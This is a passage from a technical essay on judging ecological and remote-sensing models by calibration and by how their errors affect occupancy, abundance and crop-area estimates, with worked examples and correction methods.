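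| 70% to 90% | 300 | 78% | 80% | 100 | 80% | 70% |
| Above 90% | 500 | 94% | 92% | 800 | 98% | 85% |

Both models are right on 800 pictures, so an accuracy leaderboard would show a tie. Model A's gap between confidence and accuracy is 2 points in every bin, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 2 points. Model B's ECE is 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 13 = 11.9 points.

Suppose an expert checks every picture that a model labels with less than 90% confidence and accepts the model's other labels without checking them. With model A, the accepted labels include 40 mistakes, close to the 30 expected from its confidence. With model B, they include 120 mistakes, compared with only 16 expected from its confidence.

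ECE has some weaknesses. Most of a well-trained model's predictions fall in the highest bins, which leaves few in the others, so *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) favors bins with equal numbers of predictions. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A signed version does, but positive and negative gaps can cancel out. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the scores are useful, either. A model that gives 80% confidence for every picture, and is right on 80% of them, has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help an expert choose which pictures to check.

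### How an empty site comes to look occupied

Ecologists often estimate occupancy, the probability that a species is present at a site. A standard occupancy model uses repeated visits to allow for missed animals, but it treats every detection as genuine, so a single false detection makes an empty site count as occupied.

Suppose a model falsely reports lynx in 0.2% of pictures without one, and a camera at an empty site takes 1,000 pictures. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false detection is

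1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

If lynx live at 20 of 100 such sites and the survey finds them all, about 69 of the 80 empty sites will also have a false detection, and lynx will seem to live at 89 sites. To keep the chance of a false detection at an empty site to 5%, the model could make only about one false detection in 20,000 pictures. A benchmark with a few thousand test pictures can't measure a rate that low.

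Errors are rarely independent, though. If the pictures come in bursts of ten and a branch causes false detections in either all ten frames of a burst or none, the 1,000 pictures act like 100 independent ones, and the chance of at least one false detection at an empty site falls to 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%. The average is still two false detections per empty site, but they occur at fewer sites.

Correlated errors are also harder to filter out. If errors are independent, requiring three detections before counting a site as occupied lowers the chance of a mistake from 86% to 32%. If errors come in bursts of ten, the rule has no effect unless each burst is counted as one detection. Errors can also recur at the same site throughout the season. If a tenth of the sites have a stump that triggers a false detection in 2% of pictures, and the other sites produce no false detections, the average false-alarm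 rate is still 0.2%, but each site with a stump has about 20 false detections spread over the season. Even a rule that requires detections on several different days would count those sites as occupied.

Raising the threshold reduces false detections but increases the number of missed animals. The table shows this for invented error rates, again assuming 1,000 pictures per site and independent errors. The last column is for a site where the animal appears in only three pictures.

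| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Share of animal pictures found | Empty site has a false detection | Rare animal detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2% | 90% | 86% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 0.02% | 60% | 18% | 94% |
| High | 0.002% | 30% | 2% | 66% |

Even at the high threshold, the survey would almost certainly detect a common animal that appears in 30 pictures, but it would miss the rare animal at a third of its sites. In *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*, Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues (2021) found that dropping low-scoring labels improved their estimates of occupancy and daily activity, but not their estimates of the number of species at each camera.

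If an expert can check every detection, the low threshold is often practical. A hundred empty sites would produce about 200 false detections, which are far quicker to check than all 100,000 pictures.

### Occupancy models that allow for false detections

When there are too many detections to check, the statistical model can account for the errors. *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates* (Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to do this for recordings of howler monkeys in Belize. The simplest, the Royle-Link model, has three unknowns: the share of sites that are occupied (ψ), the chance of a detection on each visit to an occupied site (p₁₁), and the chance of a false detection on each visit to an empty site (p₁₀). A standard occupancy model is the special case where p₁₀ is zero.

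Detections alone can't determine all three of the occupancy rate, the detection rate at occupied sites, and the false detection rate at empty sites. Suppose 30% of sites are occupied, with detections on 80% of visits to those sites and on 10% of visits to empty ones. The data would look the same if 70% of sites were occupied, with detections on 10% of visits to those sites and on 80% of visits to empty ones. Users normally rule out the second possibility by assuming that detections are more likely where the animal is present.

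Even with that assumption, a few genuine detections at an occupied site that animals seldom pass can look just like false alarms at an empty one. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller et al., 2011) therefore adds other information, such as how certain each detection is. People can supply this information by confirming some of the detections. For bat recordings, Banner et al. (2018) found that a false-positive model still gave reasonable estimates with half the confirmation effort, at least for the survey design and species they assumed.

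Other occupancy models use the scores directly, without a threshold, and assume that scores follow one distribution in clips with the species and another in clips without it. In Katsis and colleagues' labelled validation clips, scores on the log-odds scale averaged 2.6 with a howler monkey (standard deviation 2.3) and −2.2 without one (standard deviation 1.1). If both distributions are normal, a score of 0, equivalent to a classifier confidence of 50%, is 1.87 times as likely from a clip with a monkey as from one without. A clip with this score then has a 17% probability of containing a monkey at an occupied site where monkeys call in a tenth of the clips (odds of 1.87 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.21), and zero probability at a site with no monkeys.

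These models don't need calibrated scores, because they estimate what each score means. But they assume that a score means the same thing at every site, which would be false if some sites had a noisy river or a similar-sounding animal.

False-positive models can be difficult to use because their results depend on choices such as the threshold, and a user wouldn't know the best settings beforehand. In a study of howler monkeys, Katsis and colleagues found that these models could be about as accurate as a standard occupancy model based on human checks of each site's top-scoring clips. The human checks were unusually efficient in that study because howler monkeys are loud and the classifier was good. False-positive models might be worth the extra trouble for a quiet, rarely recorded species.

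### Recalibrating on local data

Leaderboards for satellite models generally omit calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) searched 152 papers on satellite foundation models and found none that reported a measure of it. This arguably matters little, since a user with some labelled local data can correct the confidence scores after choosing a model.

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, T, before this conversion. T is chosen so that confidence on labelled data matches accuracy as closely as possible, and a value above 1 lowers confidence.

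For a choice between two species, a confidence of *p* corresponds to a difference in logits of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Setting T = 2 halves that difference, so model B's average confidence in the top bin falls from 98% to 87.5%, close to its accuracy of 85%. Its average confidence in the other two bins becomes 67% and 52%, and its ECE falls from 11.9 points to about 2.6, nearly as good as model A's. The predicted label for each picture stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

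Model A still has an advantage. If an expert has time to check the 500 least confident labels, model A's include 160 of its 200 mistakes. Model B's include only about 125, assuming that its confidence doesn't help predict which of the 800 labels in its top bin are wrong. In this two-species example, temperature scaling doesn't change how the pictures rank by confidence, so it can't change these counts. A user comparing models should therefore also count the mistakes among each one's least confident labels.

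Camera-trap evidence partly supports the objection. Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2023), also in a paper called *Beyond accuracy*, trained five models on European wildlife pictures and tested them on surveys in the Pyrenees, the Alps and Portugal. More accurate models were generally better calibrated. In Portugal, someone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked ConvNeXt, which was slightly more accurate than the other models and also well calibrated. Its ECE was 2.4 points, compared with 5.0 for the runner-up and 34.3 for MobileNet, the only lightweight model.

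Most of these models were overconfident to some degree. Rescaling each model's confidence with a single temperature for all three surveys reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 38% on average. The gain would probably be smaller at a new site, because the researchers chose each temperature using labels from those same surveys. But the best temperatures for the more accurate models were similar across the surveys, which suggests that a correction can sometimes work at sites without labels.

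How a user combines predictions from several pictures also affects calibration. Suppose a model choosing between two species is 99% confident that one frame shows a fox and 60% confident for another frame of the same animal. Averaging the confidences gives about 80%, while averaging the logits and converting the result back to a confidence gives 92%. In Dussert and colleagues' tests, averaging confidences made the models underconfident, while averaging logits gave the best calibration and nearly the best accuracy.

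A study of bird recordings supports the objection more strongly, but also shows its limits. In *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025) tested four models on eight sets of recordings. AudioProtoPNet had the highest mean average precision, 41.4, but its confidence was 4.4 points too high on average. Perch v2 came second with 39.2, and its confidence was only 0.9 points too low when the datasets were pooled. However, its expected calibration error ranged from 1.4 to 22.5 points on the individual datasets.

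Schwinger and colleagues then corrected the scores for each species using the first ten minutes of each dataset. They used Platt scaling, which rescales the logit and adds a constant, so it can also correct scores that are consistently too high or too low. On one 33-hour dataset, AudioProtoPNet, the more precise model, went from 8.0 points overconfident to 0.6 points underconfident, while Perch went from 6.0 points underconfident to 2.5. AudioProtoPNet thus became the better calibrated model as well. These figures are signed averages, so they may be small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

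Corrections fitted on a different dataset were less reliable. When the researchers fitted a single temperature for all species on one dataset and applied it to the others, AudioProtoPNet's average error fell almost to zero on one of them but rose from 1.2 to 12.4 points on another. A user without local labels couldn't have known which result to expect.

### Thresholds for each species

BirdNET, a free program that identifies more than 6,000 species by sound, gives each three-second clip a score from 0 to 1 for each species. Wood and Kahl (2024), in *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs*, warn that these scores are not probabilities, though they look like them, and that how a score relates to accuracy differs between species. They recommend either reviewing all detections at or above a chosen score or converting the scores to probabilities.

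Symes, Sugai and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic analysis with BirdNET and (almost) no coding*, explain how to do the conversion. An expert listens to a sample of clips and marks each detection as right or wrong. The user then fits a logistic regression,

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = a + b × score,

where *p* is the probability that a detection is right. To find the score at which *p* reaches 90%, the user solves for score = (ln 9 − a)/b. In an example with 200 clips of Canada geese, the answer was 0.72. For some species the answer is above 1, which means that no threshold can give the required probability.

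Setting a separate confidence threshold for each species works better than using one for all of them, since detections of some species are often correct at a score of 0.25, while those of others are seldom correct below 0.99. But separate thresholds can't fix scores that don't distinguish correct detections from incorrect ones. Singer (2024), in *Aggregated time series features*, set thresholds for 61 species in 5,760 hours of recordings. When the thresholds used BirdNET's scores alone, at least 90% of the remaining detections were correct for only 31% of the species. Adding information from the time series of detections raised the share of species to 70%.

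A confidence threshold can't filter out some errors. For example, BirdNET may repeatedly mistake a common frog for the bird a project is looking for, with high scores each time. Symes and colleagues suggest retraining a custom model with recordings of that frog as negative examples.

### When conditions change

The goose recordings came from one day, at sites within about 700 metres of each other. At a score of 0.72, nine detections were right for every one that was wrong. If geese called only a tenth as often at another lake, but the sounds that BirdNET mistakes for geese were just as common, there would be 0.9 right detections for each wrong one. The chance that a detection with the same score was a goose would then be 47% instead of 90%. A change of season at the original sites could have the same effect.

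Changes in the images themselves can do more damage. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image encoders, the parts of models that turn an image into features, on four classification and five segmentation datasets. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one used random features as a baseline. They froze the encoders and trained only a small classifier or decoder on top. They then degraded the test images at five levels of severity with artificial sensor noise and motion blur, plus cloud in the classification tests.

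The next table gives average results for classification. Medium cloud is the third of the five levels.

| | Satellite encoders | Photograph encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean images | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| ECE, clean images | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
| ECE, medium cloud | 40.0 points | 24.1 points |
| ECE, medium cloud, after temperature scaling | 40.3 points | 25.1 points |

On clean images, the two groups were practically equal. Even the random baseline had an ECE of 3.9 points, although its accuracy was only 73.9%. Medium cloud cut the average accuracy of all 16 encoders from 84% to 34%, and nearly all of them became overconfident. Temperature scaling didn't help because the researchers fitted it on 400 clean images, as a user with no labelled cloudy images would have to do.

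The ranking of the encoders also changed. Between clean images and medium cloud, Kendall's tau was 0.39 for accuracy, meaning about three in ten pairs of encoders swapped order, and 0.07 for calibration, meaning almost half did. Under medium sensor noise, tau was 0.05 even for accuracy, so the clean-image ranking was nearly useless for predicting the ranking under noise. In segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, noise changed both rankings to a similar degree. Sixteen encoders are too few to estimate any one of these correlations precisely, but the classification rankings became less stable as each of the three kinds of corruption grew more severe.

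Users would have learned very little about calibration under cloud from a leaderboard column that measured calibration on clean images. A test on corrupted images would have been more useful, since the models ranked similarly on calibration under medium and full cloud (tau = 0.72).

These failures matter less to a user who can recognise bad images and discard them, as Skylight does with detections under cloud. Nobody would knowingly use a model with 34% accuracy, whatever its rank. Medium blur is a more realistic case because accuracy was still 66%. The ranking by accuracy held up about as well under medium blur as it did under cloud.

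Encoders pretrained on satellite images were slightly less accurate on average under corruption than those pretrained on photographs, and had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) for every combination of corruption and severity in the classification tests. Their ECE may have been higher because their features changed less as the images got worse, leaving the classifier with less evidence of a problem. But the two groups also differed in design, size and training methods, and Panopticon, a satellite encoder, made the fewest confident mistakes of all the encoders in that part of the analysis. The results therefore don't establish that satellite pretraining causes overconfidence, and fine-tuned models might behave differently.

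Scarce labels had a similar but milder effect. When Lehmann and colleagues trained the classifiers on 1% of the data instead of 75%, tau between the two rankings was 0.75 for accuracy but only 0.28 for calibration. A team with few labels should be especially wary of calibration results from a benchmark that used many.

Other remedies also had drawbacks. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat under medium cloud. A Gaussian-process classifier, which estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions for a person to check raises the accuracy of the rest on clean images, but it did almost nothing under severe corruption because so many mistakes had high confidence.

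Recalibration can thus make up for a leaderboard's lack of information about confidence, provided that the labels come from the conditions where the model will be used and the model's scores still separate right answers from wrong ones. A reserve can check this each season with 100 random pictures that the model labeled with high confidence, drawn from many cameras. If the average confidence is 95%, about five labels should be wrong. If that confidence is accurate, ten or more would be wrong less than 3% of the time, so a reserve that finds that many should refit the correction on new labels or send more pictures to an expert. As in the local test, it also needs to check some of the remaining pictures for missed animals.

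## Checking the final estimate: animal numbers, site occupancy and land area

A park counting chimpanzees or a ministry measuring cropland uses a model's labels to calculate an estimate. The error in that estimate depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Errors can cancel out in a total, but a few false detections can distort the estimate if they occur at the sites that affect it most. High accuracy and well-calibrated confidence make a good estimate more likely, but the direct way to check it is to compare it with one that doesn't depend on the model.

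### Running the analysis twice

Experts label part of the survey, and the team runs the same statistical analysis on that part twice, once with the experts' labels and once with the model's. The difference between the two results is an application metric. The same expert labels can be used to check every model, so comparing five models takes little more work than checking one.

Experts should label every picture from the cameras they check, because many analyses use the whole series of detections at a site. The comparison with the model should also include the pictures whose model labels were discarded. Whytock and colleagues discarded model labels below a confidence threshold. Occupancy estimates from the remaining model labels agreed much better with estimates from expert labels for the same pictures than with estimates from all the expert labels. The second comparison is fairer, because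 a project that discards pictures loses the records of the animals in them.

How large a difference matters depends on the survey. If the estimate from expert labels has a standard error *s*, and the model's labels shift it by *b*, the typical total error is

√(*s*² + *b*²).

When *s* is 20% of the population and *b* is 10%, the total error is 22%, so the model adds little to it. In a larger survey where *s* is 5%, the same 10% shift more than doubles the error, to 11%.

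### Chimpanzees that stare at the camera

In *Towards Application-Specific Evaluation of Vision Models*, Chan, Brookes and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on 413 videos from Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire. They estimated chimpanzee numbers by distance sampling, which models how the chance of detecting an animal falls with its distance from the camera. The method counts animals at short intervals, so a chimpanzee that stops to look at the camera adds more detections than one that walks past. Researchers therefore remove clips in which the animals react to the camera.

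Chan and colleagues trained a video classifier to find those clips. People supplied everything else, including the distances, so any difference in the estimates comes from the classifier. The table gives the estimated number of chimpanzees, with 95% intervals, under two detection models. In the half-normal model, the chance of detecting an animal declines smoothly with distance, while in the hazard-rate model it can stay flat near the camera and then drop steeply.

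| Clips with a reaction | Hazard-rate | Half-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 2,575 (1,122–4,981) | 2,529 (1,313–4,332) |
| Removed by the classifier | 2,029 (703–3,658) | 2,235 (745–3,806) |
| Removed by an expert | 1,680 (578–3,235) | 1,954 (693–4,015) |

The classifier had a mean average precision of 87.82%, yet the estimates based on it were 21% and 14% above the expert estimates. Compared with using no classifier, it still reduced the excess by 61% under one detection model and 51% under the other.

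The headline score obscures the classifier's weaker performance on clips with a reaction, which the analysis needs to remove. Average precision was only 73.95% for these clips, compared with 95.31% for clips without a reaction. The score also comes from a different dataset, and the training data included no videos from the Taï cameras. Some of the error may therefore come from the new locations rather than the choice of metric. Scoring the classifier on the Taï videos would help separate the two explanations.

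The intervals overlap almost completely, but the difference could still be real because both analyses use mostly the same videos and share much of their sampling error. Resampling the cameras and running both analyses on each resample would give an interval for the difference. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Abundance is density times area, so the two should rise by the same percentage, but density rose by only about 6% under either detection model.

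The classifier also adds fairly little to the total error in this survey. Under the hazard-rate model, the expert estimate has a standard error of 755, and the classifier's shift of 349 raises the typical total error by 10%, to 832. Switching detection models alone moves the expert estimate by 274. This result from one classifier in one survey is a warning that a high score doesn't guarantee a close estimate, but it can't show whether another classifier would have done better.

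### Which way a pigeon is looking

The second case in the same paper does compare models. Four systems locate points on pigeons' heads in three dimensions. Benchmarks score the position of those points, but researchers need the angle of the head to infer what a bird is looking at. Yaw is the left–right part of that angle.

| System | Median position error | Median angle error | Median yaw error |
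|---|---|---|---|
| LToHP | 4.12 mm | 3.61° | 3.63° |
| 3D-ViTPose | 5.09 mm | 4.17° | 5.38° |
| 3D-DLC | 5.28 mm | 3.34° | 2.37° |
| 3D-KP-RCNN | 5.46 mm | 4.23° | 4.22° |

3D-DLC ranks third on position error but first on median angle error, and two of the six pairs of methods switch order between the two rankings. However, LToHP has a lower root mean square angle error than 3D-DLC (9.3° versus 13.8°) because that measure gives large errors more weight. A user who can't tolerate occasional large errors might still prefer LToHP, the benchmark's winner.

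The change of order may not matter. Chan and colleagues set the acceptable error at 5°, because pigeons generally move their eyes by no more than that when they look at distant objects, and the objects in these experiments are usually more than 10° apart. All four systems have a median angle error below 5°, so a user could choose the fastest, except in an experiment with targets at the bird's eye level. Yaw matters most there, and 3D-ViTPose exceeds the limit, although an earlier paper had recommended it as the most accurate system other than LToHP. Even with a median below 5°, almost half the frames could have errors above 5°, so a user who needs every frame to be right would need to check the whole distribution of errors.

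### Better agreement, worse count

A wallaby survey on King Island, off Tasmania, is a clearer example of how the accuracy of labels can differ from the accuracy of the estimates based on them. Anschau, Denman and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Thresholds*, estimated the number of wallabies and pademelons, a smaller relative, near 33 cameras. Three people spent about two weeks checking the model's detections over a seven-week period. The researchers then repeated the analysis with unchecked detections at four confidence thresholds.

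Their abundance model uses only whether each camera detected an animal in each week, and infers numbers from how often that happens. If each animal has a chance *r* of being detected in a week, a camera with *N* animals nearby detects at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

With *r* = 0.2, ten animals give a detection in 89% of weeks and fifteen give one in 96%, so a few extra detections can add many animals to the estimate.

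| Labels | Camera-weeks that match the manual check | False detections | Missed detections | Estimated animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual check | – | – | – | 142 |
| No threshold | 90% | 15 | 5 | 241 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 87% | 8 | 18 | 181 |
| Threshold 0.75 | 86% | 4 | 24 | 148 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 85% | 3 | 27 | 117 |

The results with no threshold agreed best with the manual check, so someone tuning for accuracy or F1 would have chosen that setting, but it gave the worst estimate, 70% too high. It reported animals in 15 of the 32 camera-weeks that had none. A threshold of 0.75 produced more errors in total, but the missed detections roughly offset the false ones.

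This match doesn't make 0.75 a safe threshold elsewhere. The estimate falls steadily from 241 to 117 as the threshold rises, so some threshold was bound to give an estimate near the manual one of 142, and only the manual check could show which. The researchers included 0.75 because it is the default in a widely used program, which makes the match a little more impressive. But the manual estimate has a 95% interval from 56 to 377, and the comparison comes from a single survey.

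Anschau and colleagues point out a way to reduce the reviewing in the expert version. The abundance model requires only a yes or no for each camera and week, so a reviewer can stop at the first confirmed animal. Only the weeks without one need a full review.

### Species counts, occupancy and daily activity

Some ecological results are much less sensitive to errors in the labels. Whytock and colleagues tested a model for 26 kinds of Central African animals on pictures from 227 new cameras in Gabon. 77.63% of its labels were right, but when they plotted the number of species per camera from model labels against the number from expert labels, the slope was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Repeated pictures of a species help because one correct label is enough to put it on a camera's list.

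The researchers also compared activity patterns, which describe when animals are active over 24 hours. After dropping labels below 70% confidence, they found no significant difference between the two versions for any of the four species they tested. The patterns could still differ, because a test with few pictures can miss a real difference.

Occupancy matched well for three of the same four species. With a 90% threshold, R² between the two sets of estimates was 0.91 for leopards and 0.82 for both elephants and golden cats, but only 0.096 for chimpanzees. The model's F1 at a 70% threshold gave no hint of this, as it was 0.86 for both chimpanzees and golden cats. The two species had different kinds of error:

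| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Occupancy R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden cat | 96.0% | 78.0% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Chimpanzee | 83.5% | 88.4% | 0.86 | 0.096 |

Whytock and colleagues suspect that the model often missed chimpanzees. But the model found a larger share of the chimpanzee pictures than of the golden cat pictures, so false detections seem a more likely cause. A single false detection can make an empty site look occupied, at least in occupancy models that don't account for such errors.

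In *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024) looked at more species, using surveys from the Maasai Mara in Kenya, with 176 cameras, and around Bardia National Park in Nepal, with 148. After they removed species with too few pictures, 20 species remained in Kenya and 8 in Nepal. They compared four network designs and deliberately made the models worse by mislabelling between 1% and 50% of the training pictures and by cutting the training set to as little as 1% of its size.

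The number of species per camera stayed close to the expert figure with up to 10% of the training labels wrong, or with half of the training pictures removed. The choice among the four network designs made little difference, so a leaderboard ranking them would have been of little use to a team that wants species counts. Time spent on clean labels would have helped more.

Conclusions about single species were less reliable. The Kenya analysis tested whether each species occupied more sites far from settlements, farms and other human development. Expert labels showed this pattern for four species. The models' labels consistently reproduced it for elephants and zebras, missed it for eland and gave mixed results for topi. They also produced false effects. For Grant's gazelle, expert labels showed no clear effect, but the models' labels often suggested a preference for sites near people. The models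 had probably confused it with Thomson's gazelle, which looks similar, had ten times as many training pictures and did show that preference with expert labels.

In Nepal, expert labels showed that nilgai, a large antelope, occupied more sites outside the protected area. No version of the model reproduced this result. Sambar deer were more common in the national park, and the standard model missed that too. Some versions trained on damaged data did reproduce the sambar result, but apparently because they labelled other species as sambar. Checking only whether the final answer is right can therefore make a bad model look good, so it helps to look at the errors behind a match too.

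Similarity between species was a problem as well as rarity. The models got grey langurs right with 391 training pictures but were inconsistent on topi with 1,440. Langurs are monkeys, and are easier to tell apart from neighbouring species than topi are from other grazing antelopes.

Across all these experiments, classification error predicted errors in activity patterns fairly well but errors in occupancy only weakly, and not at all when the researchers varied the share of wrong training labels. Several choices may have made the results look better or worse than they would in practice. The training and test pictures came from the same cameras at different times, which makes the test easier. Some comparisons left out species that a model failed to detect, so they excluded the worst failures. On the other hand, Bevan and colleagues counted a response as present only if its 95% interval excluded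 zero, so a small shift in an estimate can change whether a response counts.

In some cases, automation did little harm. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Maik Henrich and colleagues in which a program measured the distances between animals and cameras. Density estimates for ten species based on the program's measurements didn't differ significantly from those based on manual ones.

### Two maps of the same crops

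For land area, we can see exactly how a map's errors affect the final estimate. Suppose a region of 100,000 hectares has 10,000 hectares of crops. Map A misses 4,000 hectares of the crops and marks no other land as crops. Map B misses 3,000 hectares and wrongly marks 3,000 hectares of other land as crops.

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 94% |
| F1 for crops | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Mapped crop area | 6,000 ha | 10,000 ha |
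| Error in area | 40% too low | None |

Map A wins on both benchmark metrics, but a ministry that adds up the crop pixels should use map B.

Map B's total is accurate only if its two kinds of error are equal, and they won't stay equal if the amount of cropland changes. The map misses 30% of crops and wrongly marks one-thirtieth of other land as crops. If the crop area later falls to 5,000 hectares and these rates stay the same, map B will show 3,500 + 95,000/30 ≈ 6,700 hectares, which is 33% too high. Map A will show 3,000. The true area and map A's total will both have halved, while map B's total will have fallen by only a third. Map A is therefore better for tracking the trend, even though its total is 40% too low.

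### Correcting the area with a labelled sample

A ministry doesn't have to add up pixels. *Satellite Data Shows Resilience of Tigrayan Farmers in Crop Cultivation* (2023), which measured cropland in Ethiopia during the civil war, rejects pixel counts because every map contains errors, and estimates area from a labelled sample instead. Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2013), in *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change*, set out the usual method. The ministry picks random points within each class of the map, and people find out what is really there from field visits or detailed images. The estimated crop area is

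area = *A* × Σ *W*ᵢ*p*ᵢ,

where *A* is the total area, *W*ᵢ is the share of the map in class *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share of sampled points in that class that are really crops. Its standard error is

*A* × √(Σ *W*ᵢ² *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / (*n*ᵢ − 1)),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of points in class *i*.

For map A, suppose the ministry labels 100 points in the mapped crops and 400 elsewhere. All 100 are crops, and so are 17 of the 400. The estimate is

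100,000 × (0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 17/400) ≈ 10,000 hectares,

with a standard error of about 950. The 95% interval runs from about 8,100 to 11,900 hectares, well above the 6,000 from counting pixels. The same calculation works for map B, so neither map now gives a biased total.

The better map is the one that leaves less uncertainty. The standard error is smallest when the number of points in each class is proportional to *W*ᵢ√(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)), which puts more points in map classes that are large or where errors are common. The table compares this allocation with other ways to place 500 points.

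| Placement of 500 points | Standard error, map A | Standard error, map B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal for each map | 850 ha | 930 ha |
| 100 in mapped crops, 400 elsewhere | 950 ha | 930 ha |
| At random over the region, then weighted by map class | 880 ha | 1,000 ha |
| At random, without using a map | 1,340 ha | 1,340 ha |

With the ideal placement, the more accurate map, A, again does slightly better. Map B would need about 600 points to match it. Map A's advantage depends on knowing in advance that all of its mapped crops are right, so that every point can go elsewhere. If the ministry takes the sensible precaution of placing 100 points in the mapped crops, map B does very slightly better. Either map is far better than none, since without one the ministry would need about 1,250 points to match map A with the ideal placement.

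For a regional total, then, a labelled sample matters much more than the choice between these two maps. The sample helps less with smaller areas. If the region has ten similar districts with 50 points each, the standard error for a district is at least 270 hectares, or 27% of its crop area, even with map A. The sample also doesn't correct the map itself. The correction in *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) changes the area estimates but leaves every pixel as it was. An inspector who uses the map to decide which fields to visit still needs accurate pixels.

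Rare changes are particularly hard to measure. Olofsson and colleagues give an invented example in which a map shows 18,000 hectares of deforestation. A sample of about 640 pixels gives 21,158 hectares, plus or minus 6,158. That interval includes the map's figure, so the sample doesn't establish that the map is too low. The interval is wide because some deforestation falls in the huge area mapped as stable forest, where each sampled pixel represents about 1,750 hectares. Finding one more deforested pixel there would raise the estimate by 8%.

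### Correcting a count from known error rates

A similar correction works for counts of pictures. Let *p* be the true share of pictures that show a lynx, *s* the share of lynx pictures that the model flags, and *f* the share of other pictures that it flags by mistake. The model flags a share

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers.

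Suppose a reserve has 10,000 pictures and its model has *s* = 80% and *f* = 2%. If the model flags 278 pictures as lynx, the corrected share is (0.0278 − 0.02)/0.78 = 0.01, or 100 lynx pictures. The raw count is almost three times the corrected count.

Without the correction, a trend can nearly disappear. If the number of lynx pictures halves to 50, the model still flags 239 pictures, so the raw count falls by only 14%. As *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows for a problem in drug discovery, the difference between two samples is multiplied by *s* − *f* when the error rates are the same in both. If the rates change between years, perhaps because of snow or new cameras, the raw figures can move in the wrong direction.

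The correction needs precise error rates. If the reserve measured *f* on 1,000 pictures without lynx, the standard error of *f* would be 0.44 percentage points. That alone would give the corrected count of 100 a standard error of about 56, so its 95% interval would include zero. *Beyond survivorship bias* also warns that a weak classifier can leave the corrected interval too wide to be useful.

*Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) describes this method and an alternative, the calibration estimator, which uses the share of predictions in each class that are correct. It works like the area estimator above. An expert could check all 278 flagged pictures, find 80 lynx, and then check 1,000 random pictures from the other 9,722. About two of those should show a lynx, which implies that the model missed about 20 in all. The estimated total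 is again 100, but its standard error is only about 14. The reserve needs local labels for this method because precision depends on how common lynx are. Rogan and Gladen's formula is more useful when the only labels come from elsewhere and the model recognises animals equally well in both places.

Both methods correct the number of pictures. Estimating the number of animals from that count requires another model, such as distance sampling, which has its own errors.

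### When the correcting labels are wrong or unrepresentative

All these corrections rely on the expert labels being correct. If the people who check map A's points mistake 2% of other land for crops, that adds 1,800 hectares to an estimate of 10,000, about twice the standard error. Labelling more points won't reduce this error. Olofsson and colleagues warn that small errors in reference labels can cause large biases, and recommend having several people label some of the same points to see how often they disagree.

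Camera-trap labels have the same weakness. Whytock and colleagues found a picture so dark that experts had labelled it blank, while the model labelled it a red duiker, a small antelope. Brightening the picture revealed the duiker. It makes sense to have a second expert check the disagreements between the model and the first expert, and a random sample of their agreements, before blaming either.

The labels also have to represent the whole area. Field teams often label the plots that are easy to reach. *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) simulated six such habits in five European regions where farmers declare the crop on every plot. Labelling mainly large plots made a model's macro-F1 appear as much as 0.20 too high. Labelling near roads made almost no difference there, so an unrepresentative sample doesn't always mislead.

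The researchers corrected the scores by giving more weight to labelled plots that resemble rarely visited land. A second model estimates the probability *q* that a plot with given satellite features comes from the labelled set instead of the region as a whole, and each label gets the weight (1 − *q*)/*q*. For the most misleading way of collecting labels in each region, holding out 5-kilometre blocks still overestimated macro-F1 by as much as 0.18. Weighting reduced the largest average error to 0.07. In Kenya, where labels were collected with helmet-mounted cameras along roads, weighting lowered the estimated macro-F1 from 0.93 to 0.61, but nobody has the complete labels needed to check that figure.

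Weighting has a price, which the effective sample size measures:

*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

If 90 labels have weight 1 and 10 have weight 20, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 21 equally weighted labels. The Kenyan result also depends on a few heavily weighted labels. Weighting can't correct for land unlike anything the team labelled, so a few visits to remote plots may improve the estimate more than hundreds of extra roadside labels.

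### Correcting relationships as well as totals

Many users want to know what drives a quantity, as Bevan and colleagues did when they related occupancy to human settlements. A corrected total doesn't answer that question. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, apply prediction-powered inference, which computes a result from the model's predictions and then uses a random labelled sample to estimate and remove its bias. For a simple average, the formula is

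average prediction + average of (true value − prediction) over the labelled sample.

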